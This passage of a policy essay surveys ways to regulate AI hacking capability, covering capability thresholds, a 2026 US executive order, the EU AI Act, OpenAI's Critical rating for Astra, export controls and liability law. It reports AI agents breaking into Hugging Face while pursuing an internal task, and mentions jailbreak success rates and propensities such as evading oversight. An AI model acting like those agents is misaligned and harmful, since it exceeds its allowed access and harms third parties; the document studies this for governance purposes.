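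Any threshold a legislature picks will need revision. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the state's plans, warned that a threshold could cover too much, too little or both at once, and that lawmakers tend to leave out a way to correct it. The EU and California both included one. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. A year may be a long time to wait, because METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

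## Rules that classify systems by what they can do

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI directs officials to measure how well a model can hack, and to treat it differently if it does well enough. The order contains no compute threshold. A rule of this kind avoids the errors of the FLOP count, because it can cover a small model that writes working attacks and exclude a huge one that can't, but applying it involves all the difficulties of measuring ability.

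### The executive order of June 2026

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

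The officials also had to design a voluntary scheme, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft from the previous month allowed 90 days, and that an early unsigned version would have made the scheme mandatory. Section 3(c) of the final order, however, bars anyone from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

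That bar applies only to section 3, and the government has other powers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that, in the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the administration's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A developer that has seen this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

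The administration met its 1 August deadline but did not make the framework public. An official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part.

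OpenAI is one of them. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). A week later the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and by then a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to release it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies got.

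Outsiders therefore know what kind of ability the government measures, but not how much of it a model must have to be covered. Stockfish is certainly not covered, and Astra very probably is. For a model between Astra and an ordinary programming assistant, only the government and perhaps the developer can say whether it is covered.

### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU

The EU's AI Act also classifies general-purpose models by capability, although its best-known threshold is a FLOP count. Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A general-purpose model must perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so a chess network doesn't qualify, however well it plays.

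A model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must test the model (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

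The European Commission can designate a model below the compute line if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in an annex include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its size and its number of users. So if a small general-purpose model could write attacks as well as Mythos Preview does, the Commission could bring it under the same duties. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

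If a rule defines the capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a model can stop meeting the definition as newer models improve, even though it can do as much as before. For example, a model that scores 60 on a hacking test might match the best score when it is released but fall short two years later, when the best score is 90. It could still break into every system it could break into before, unless somebody had fixed the flaws.

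The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance with the Act, covers more than capability. An appendix to its safety chapter sorts the sources of systemic risk into model capabilities, model propensities, and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The capabilities include offensive hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight. The propensities include lawlessness, resistance to goal changes and collusion with other AI systems.

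"Affordances" has an unusually wide meaning in the Code. The term covers access to tools and computing power, but also the release strategy, the number of users, the level of human oversight and the balance between attack and defence. Most of these are circumstances, not means of action. The Code thus includes three of the five answers to what makes a program dangerous. However, developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities or estimates of risk.

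### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The definitions for hacking rely on the idea of a zero-day exploit, which is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains High as the ability to do either of two things:

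- develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems;
- meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

A model is Critical, OpenAI wrote in August 2026, if it can do either of these:

- find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

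A model rated High can help a skilled person do harm, while one rated Critical can do it without such a person. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In August it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it announced that Astra met the definition, the first model to do so.

The evidence came from tests led by experts. According to Al Bayan's *ألتمان*, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened web browser, escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. Al Bayan adds that outsiders can hardly assess the company's safety claims without independent confirmation.

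Whether Astra meets the definition depends partly on what "hardened" means. If AISI's Zero Energy network counts as hardened, the classification is easy to defend. If "hardened" means what Irregular meant by "fully hardened", OpenAI may have classified Astra too high. "Many" is just as open to interpretation. A published definition still helps, because people can at least see which words they disagree about.

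Two days after the classification, OpenAI began to release the model (the date is in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Critical therefore did not mean that the public could not have it. What changed was how the company guarded the model and who could use which parts of its ability:

- OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted the saved copies of its weights and monitored its use of tools, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.
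- Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking capabilities.
- Some cybersecurity customers got the model on 3 September and other paying customers were to follow, but not people on the free or cheapest plans (Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).
- Safeguards could pause or stop a task that looked like misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says OpenAI warned that this would sometimes happen to legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

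OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once, compared with over 99% for the predecessor. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may notice and block the account before the tenth, so the protection depends on monitoring as well as refusals.

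The three schemes differ in almost everything except their reliance on capability:

| | US executive order | EU AI Act | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that counts | Hacking | General ability near the frontier | Hacking, biology and chemistry, AI improving itself |
| Who decides | NSA director | Developer or Commission | OpenAI |
| Criteria | Secret | Public but broad | Public but broad |
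| What follows | Voluntary government access before release | Legal duties to test and reduce risks | Company safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too |

### Testing a model that already exists

A capability test, unlike a FLOP count, can't be run until there is a model to test. By then, thieves can copy the weights and the model can do damage inside the company. The test itself can give a model the chance to do damage, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

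The executive order provides for review before release, which may be too late. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, O'Brien points out that companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them. He wants the NSA to consider those models too.

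A developer can reduce the problem by assuming that the next model will cross the threshold, and by testing it repeatedly during training. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was already planning as though each new model could reach High. Scores can rise quickly enough to justify this. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If the threshold had been 70%, with an alarm at 50%, a developer who saw only these two results would have had no warning before a model crossed the threshold. Tests during training can be much closer together than releases, so they should give more warning.

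The precautions then also have to start with training. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of the process. In October three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, such as confirming that containment works before agents resume (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Training computation is still useful here because regulators can use it to choose which runs to watch before anyone can test the result.

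### Making too little testing costly

Test results depend on how much effort goes into testing, so a developer that wants a low score can get one by allowing the system few tokens or stopping the test early. How much this matters depends on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose a rule covers any model that succeeds at a stated attack, with a stated budget, more than 10% of the time. If a regulator has to show that a model's success rate is above 10%, a model that fails in all ten attempts is not covered, even though its true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 10%, ten failures are not enough. The model has to fail 29 times in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 to fall below 0.05. If the developer tests too little, the rule covers its model by default.

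OpenAI followed something like the second version when it tightened its controls on Astra because it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Even with the burden of proof reversed, a developer could easily collect 29 failures by using a bad prompt and poor scaffolding, so someone with no stake in the result also has to try to make the model succeed.

Outside testers need time for this. Theo Bearman, also at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and he wants longer access. The 30 days in the executive order are probably enough to run a test that already exists. A typical run on AISI's hardest network took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours, so 48 runs would fit even one after another, and testers can run many at once. But AISI took five months to build that test, so a government that waits for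 the model before designing its own will not finish in 30 days.

### Secret questions and a secret pass mark

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether their models are covered, and that the criteria don't go through the public comment usual for federal standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. The order's wording is ambiguous about who sets the standard. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes it to mean that several agencies set the threshold and the director only decides which models are over it.

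There are good reasons to keep the test secret. If developers saw the tasks, they could train their models on them, and the scores would stop measuring general skill. Some tasks might also contain real, unpatched flaws. But testers can still publish what the test covers and the threshold score, as an exam board publishes its syllabus and pass mark. De Mooy gives a precedent from export control, where for decades the US government published thresholds such as encryption bit length, so that companies could work out their duties, but kept its assessment methods classified.

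An equivalent rule for hacking might cover a model that can break into a company network of a stated size and level of protection, unaided and within a stated budget. Such a rule would give an attacker almost no useful information. De Mooy also wants a written explanation for each decision, a right of appeal and yearly statistics on the reviews. The Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

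The NSA may have better tests than anyone else, and a public standard does not require it to give them up. Without such a standard, people have to take the NSA's conclusions on trust. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that recent discoveries by American AI companies affect some current cryptography but pose no immediate and widespread threat. They may be right, but a bank can't check their assessment. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not say which systems are affected.

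Company thresholds may soon get more outside scrutiny. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment and has an external auditor examine its controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't set detailed standards for what auditors must test.

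### Open models catch up

AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a company withholds a cyber capability in April, an open model with a similar capability may therefore be available by autumn, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

The lag varies with the task. Kimi K3 succeeded once on AISI's simulated company network less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it was still far behind the best models at building attacks from known flaws.

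A threshold that delays attackers by only a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. In the earlier example, an organisation needs 90 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 3 days to build an attack. If defenders find the flaw on the first day and attackers get a comparable tool 120 days later (the short end of AISI's estimate), the organisation finishes patching before attackers have the tool. If defenders find the flaw only on day 100, they have a head start of 20 days, and the organisation is exposed for 90 − 20 − 3 = 67 days. This assumes that the closed model's safeguards prevent attackers from using it in the meantime.

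The agencies take the same approach in their December statement. They expect these capabilities to be widely used, including by criminals and hostile states, and urge companies to strengthen their systems before that happens.

Raising an ageing threshold makes sense if the targets have become harder to attack, or if another model above the threshold would add little to what attackers already have. Legislators are also tempted to raise it simply because so many models now exceed it. That is a poor reason, since the ability to break into hospitals is more dangerous when many models have it.

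### The same ability in attack and defence

Attackers and defenders need the same skills, so no hacking score can distinguish a tool for attack from a tool for defense. Williamson argues in CEPA's online journal that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders lagging behind them. Hugging Face's trouble with safeguards during the July attack gives some support to his concern.

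A threshold can identify the models that require a decision about who may use them, without settling that decision. Under section 3 of the executive order, a "covered frontier model" is a candidate for review before release. But under section 2, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Choosing the users is then the hard part. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations had access under the summer's arrangements, with no published criteria for selecting them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the administration could use the government's role against companies it is in conflict with. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Even a fair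 list may not help the weakest defenders much. Jam Kraprayoon, another think tank researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, says that hospitals with small security teams need tools that fit their work, and people to install them, as well as a powerful model.

### The Wassenaar control on "intrusion software"

Governments tried to control hacking tools by their function well before language models could write them. Some 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spying programs to repressive governments, its members added controls relating to "intrusion software".

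To meet the definition, software had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The members controlled systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software, a term that includes technical information.

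Security researchers objected that this described much of their daily work. To show that a flaw is serious, they often write a small program that gets past a protection and runs outside instructions. Under the rules, explaining the method to a colleague in another country could require an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers won prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers could then fix.

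The Commerce Department dropped its proposal, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. The United States issued its own rules in 2021.

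The phrase "specially designed" would make the control a poor fit for today's models. It rightly excludes Stockfish, but Anthropic could argue that it also excludes Mythos Preview because the company did not train the model to hack. Yet Mythos Preview generates working attacks better than many tools made for that purpose. The executive order avoids this gap because it classifies models only by how well they perform.

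The definition of intrusion software still depends on function, but since the 2017 exemptions, whether a researcher needs a licence can also depend on why the information is being transferred. For example, a researcher may not need a licence to send a description of how to build an attack to the company that will repair the flaw, but may need one to sell the same description to a foreign buyer who wants to use it.

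## Rules about purpose, use, developers and harm

The Wassenaar exemptions made licensing depend partly on why someone sends information abroad. Criminal law on hacking tools had relied on purpose since 2001, when European and other states signed the Convention on Cybercrime in Budapest. Article 6 requires them to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, such as break-ins and sabotage, if the offender intends that somebody use it for such a crime.

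### Programs made for crime

The drafters wanted Article 6 to leave out dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which is not a binding interpretation, calls the article's wording a "reasonable compromise" that will usually exclude them. The article also exempts authorised security testing.

Germany added a matching offence to its Criminal Code in 2007. Section 202c applies to anyone who prepares a computer crime by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit one. The maximum sentence was a year in prison until parliament raised it to two years in 2015. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section might make criminals of them:

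- The manager of a security firm, whose clients paid it to attack their own networks. The firm used ordinary analysis tools, but also malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums.
- A computer science professor in Berlin, who gave his students tools such as nmap, a program that attackers often use to gather information about a target. He knew that a few students had misused them.
- A Linux user who had nmap on his computer.

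In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the BVerfG dismissed all three complaints as inadmissible because the section did not cover what the complainants had done. To explain this, the judges distinguished a program's purpose from its suitability for crime. In ordinary German, they noted, a purpose is something a person aims at. Other sections of the Code, such as the one on equipment for forging money, do refer to suitability, so parliament could have used that word here. The government had also told parliament that suitability was not enough. Stuckenberg's *Stellungnahme*, an expert statement to parliament, had given the practical reason for this, that people can commit computer crimes with harmless everyday programs.

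Under the court's reading, section 202c covers a program only if its developer made or altered it for committing such crimes. That intention must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or in the developer's advertising. Nobody had shown this for nmap. The malicious programs from the forums probably did meet the test, but the manager still wasn't preparing a crime, because his clients had agreed to the attacks.

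The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program has no definite purpose, because that depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The court avoided this problem by considering the developer's intention. But that makes section 202c a test of the developer's guilt, and a well-meaning developer can make a very dangerous program.

A general language model therefore falls almost entirely outside the test. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to be an assistant and gave it to people who repair software. The model's skill at writing attacks makes it suitable for crime, perhaps especially so, but the court said even special suitability isn't enough. The test covers a crude password stealer that its author advertises to thieves, although that program can do far less damage than the model.

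The test can still cover tools that criminals build with a model. Somebody who retrains a downloaded model to write ransomware and sells it as an extortion tool has adapted a program primarily for crime. Software that a gang builds around a model to attack hospitals would probably qualify too.

A rule about purpose cannot cover an attack that nobody intended, such as the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. The American law against hacking has a similar gap, since it punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

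Section 202c is rightly narrow, because a broader offence could send the professor to prison for what his students did. But a government that wants developers of capable models to take precautions needs a different kind of rule.

### Rules that apply where someone uses a system

A use-based rule sets duties according to what an AI system is used for. The EU's AI Act, for instance, counts sorting job applications as a high-risk use, so a company that uses a language model for this has duties it would not have if it used the same model to write children's stories.

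*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers should generally prefer such rules. It starts with programs built for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay. A tester can compare the program's predictions with what borrowers did, and another tester can repeat the comparison. Programs that choose tenants or employees raise much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of rules can cover them.

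General-purpose models lack this common ground. A model may discriminate when it screens job applicants, invent facts or expose a client's secrets when it drafts legal documents, and introduce security flaws when it writes code. According to Wang and colleagues, these uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and training computation, which are poor guides to any of the harms. A rule for the model itself is therefore likely to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend regulating uses and their effects, relying on technical proxies sparingly, and looking for places to intervene along the whole chain of events that leads to a harm.

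This advice fits the view that danger lies mostly in a system's circumstances. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, adds a practical reason for it. Governments already regulate AI applications within their borders but would find it much harder to regulate frontier development, partly because they would struggle to verify compliance.

Hacking is the hardest case for Wang and colleagues. A model that can write working attacks has that ability whether its customer is a bank or a publisher of children's books, so a regulator can target a danger shared across customers. The regulator also learns much more from testing that ability than from a FLOP count, and testing the model once is cheaper than checking a thousand customers.

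Use-based rules may also take effect too late. Suppose a regulator notices a harmful use and stops it only after 20 incidents. If each incident costs $100,000, the delay costs $2 million, which may be a fair price for leaving other uses alone. If one incident can cost $10 billion, as NotPetya did, the regulator can't afford to wait for an incident before acting. Lawmakers can ban the use in advance, but hacking into hospitals is already a crime, and the people who do it ignore the ban.

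The July attack also happened before anyone had deployed the research model that did most of the damage. Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that most existing and proposed AI regulations start to apply only at external deployment. Lawmakers could cover such cases by treating dangerous tests as a regulated use, much as they regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. They would then have to define which models make a test dangerous, which would again require measuring capability.

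### Rules for large developers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that laws on frontier AI should regulate large AI developers rather than models or uses.

Rules triggered by a company's size have several advantages. Revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts, so nobody has to run a hacking test to find out who is covered. A company also stays covered if it finds a way to train with less computation, so such a rule would cover the Claude models of 2026 that apparently fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The duties can extend to models the company never releases, and to how it guards its weights and isolates its tests. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had these duties in July whatever its research model had scored.

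A company's size doesn't show how dangerous its AI is. A law written for companies that spend billions would not cover a start-up that spends $20 million retraining an open model for hacking, but it might make a large company with only harmless AI products pay for audits. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on the large company by keeping the initial duties light, but they still need some way to reach a small developer with a very capable model.

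Ball's April 2026 essay, written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, is about what a government should require. He rejects nationalisation, partly because up to half of the research staff at the leading companies are foreigners, whom a government project might not be able to employ. He also rejects licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He doubts that one agency could handle such a wide range of risks, and thinks it would have too much power and attract political pressure from both sides. But he thinks there is little case for doing nothing after Mythos Preview.

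He proposes that developers disclose more about the most serious risks, that the federal government pay for specialised testing, and that private organisations inspect the largest developers. Like auditors, these organisations would check whether a company's claims about its safeguards are true. His early examples are METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models.

An earlier paper by Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to set standards, as *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains. As an incentive, a developer that chose to meet those standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

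Private verification has two weaknesses. The first is that developers who can choose their verifier may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. A government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it notices the leniency. The second is that a company can make modest promises and keep them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

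### The FRONTIER Act after the elections

The FRONTIER Act would put several of these ideas into federal law. It grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

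Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill itself on 23 July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to do the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

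*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) instead describes the duties as depending on what a system can do. The bill seems to combine the two approaches. Companies that train frontier models would have the heaviest duties and those that only use other companies' tools the lightest, but the full licensing scheme depends on revenue and AI spending.

The June draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. The future of SB 315, the Illinois law and the newest of the three, therefore depended partly on Congress.

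In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January if it doesn't pass before then.

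The new majority is of limited help to the bill, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the need for Republican votes will favour bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act, but notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates. The Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

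According to the National Law Review, federal rules that block state laws have become much less likely because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. SB 315 and the other state laws will therefore probably stay in force whether or not the FRONTIER Act passes.

### Wild animals and known biters

Strict liability means having to pay for a harm even without being at fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. The neighbour has to pay for the injury, however carefully he kept the tiger.

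English and American judges traditionally held the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable because of the animal's species. They held the keeper of a dog or another domestic animal strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal had an unusual dangerous tendency. Lawyers sometimes call the rule for domestic animals the "one-bite rule", because the first bite often gave the owner that knowledge. Many American states have since made dog owners liable for the first bite.

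The two rules correspond to judging an AI system by its kind and judging it by its propensities. They can lead to different results for the same animal, as the 1957 English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* shows. A trained circus elephant was frightened by a small dog, ran after it and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a species count as dangerous.

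Under a rule like that, Anthropic could not defend itself after a break-in by showing that Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model it had trained. The company's own tests would matter a great deal under the one-bite rule, because they could show whether it knew of a dangerous tendency.

The species rule is partly a rule about capability. Britain's Animals Act 1971 defines a species as dangerous if it isn't commonly domesticated in the British Isles and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The last condition can cover a gentle animal if it is big enough, so an elephant keeper doesn't escape liability by proving that elephants rarely hurt anyone.

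The one-bite rule would work badly for AI models, because developers replace them every few months. If each new version were treated as a new dog, the developer would escape liability under the rule for the first harm each version caused. A court could avoid this by treating what OpenAI learned about one model as a warning about its successors, which seems reasonable when they share training methods. The rule also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous tendencies, because it doesn't hold them liable for tendencies they had no reason to know about.

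The species rule is also hard to apply, because it is unclear what counts as a species of AI. All adult tigers are strong enough to kill a person, but "language model" covers both Mythos Preview and an untrained network that produces gibberish. A better equivalent of a species would be the class of agents that can cause severe damage when unrestrained, whatever their algorithm. Stockfish would be outside that class, and nobody would need to know how it was built to exclude it.

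### Liability for what an AI agent does

American law currently treats a company more leniently when its AI agent commits a break-in than when an employee does. Weil points out that if an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had hired and trained the person carefully. Because an AI agent is not legally an employee, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. That would be difficult, since there is no settled standard of care for testing such models and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

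Proving negligence may become easier. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo says OpenAI could have relied on the lack of precedent, but later defendants can't. He says it shouldn't be hard to prove that a company could have foreseen such an incident "now that it's begun to happen". He thinks a criminal case would probably fail, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness.

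Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI development, as there is for blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for the same standard and suggests that a model's user and the company hosting it could be jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Both argue that a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro adds that under strict liability, courts would not have to work out from current research what reasonable care is.

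Simply treating the agent as an employee would leave a gap in liability. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The July agents resembled the first bouncer because they were trying to complete the task OpenAI had set. Weil says that an agent pursuing an unintended goal acquired in training would resemble the second, so its developer would probably not be liable for the behaviour that most worries safety researchers. Making the developer strictly liable would close this gap.

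*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post about the July attack, goes further by proposing that whoever deploys an AI system be liable for its actions as if they had taken them themselves, under both criminal and civil law. Where a crime requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI had it.

Several readers objected to the criminal liability. One said that if his dog bites someone, he should pay for the stitches, but nobody should treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author answered that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. Another reader replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's misconduct. Anyone who wanted to run a model could also set up a shell company to take the blame.

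The civil version is more convincing. A victim needs compensation whether or not anyone is guilty, and a fine or a prison sentence does not provide it. The criminal version would also require courts to decide whether a program can intend anything. They could adopt a purely behavioural definition of intent, but under strict civil liability they would not need to decide the question.

Strict liability also does little harm if a legislature defines "AI" too broadly. Stockfish's developers would pay almost nothing because the program causes almost no damage, whereas a licensing rule that covered them by mistake would cost them money every year. But strict liability can discourage useful releases. Suppose a tool would prevent $50 million of damage to the public and cause $20 million, while earning its developer $10 million. Society would gain from the tool, but a developer who had to pay for all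 the damage it caused would lose $10 million by releasing it.

Liability also works poorly for disasters larger than the developer's wealth. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *H* the harm and *W* the most the developer can pay. The public's expected loss is *pH*, but the developer expects to pay only

*p* × min(*H*, *W*).

If *p* is one in 1,000, *H* is $1 trillion and *W* is $100 billion, the public's expected loss is $1 billion a year and the developer's is only $100 million. The developer would save money by refusing a $300 million precaution that removed the whole risk.

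Weil proposes two remedies. One is compulsory liability insurance, with requirements that "scale with potentially dangerous model capabilities", as Harvard (2026) put it when announcing a talk of his. The other is punitive damages after smaller incidents, to make the developer pay for the larger disaster it risked. In the example, the developer would not have to cover $900 million a year in expected losses. If the same conduct has a 10% chance each year of causing a small incident, a court would have to add $9 billion to the damages for that incident, since 10% of $9 billion is $900 million.

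But nobody knows *p*. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the right addition is $900 million, and if it is one in 100, it is $90 billion. A court would have to choose among these figures after an incident that may have cost a few million dollars. Insurers face the same problem when they set a premium, but they can adjust it each year and require better containment or more testing before covering a model.

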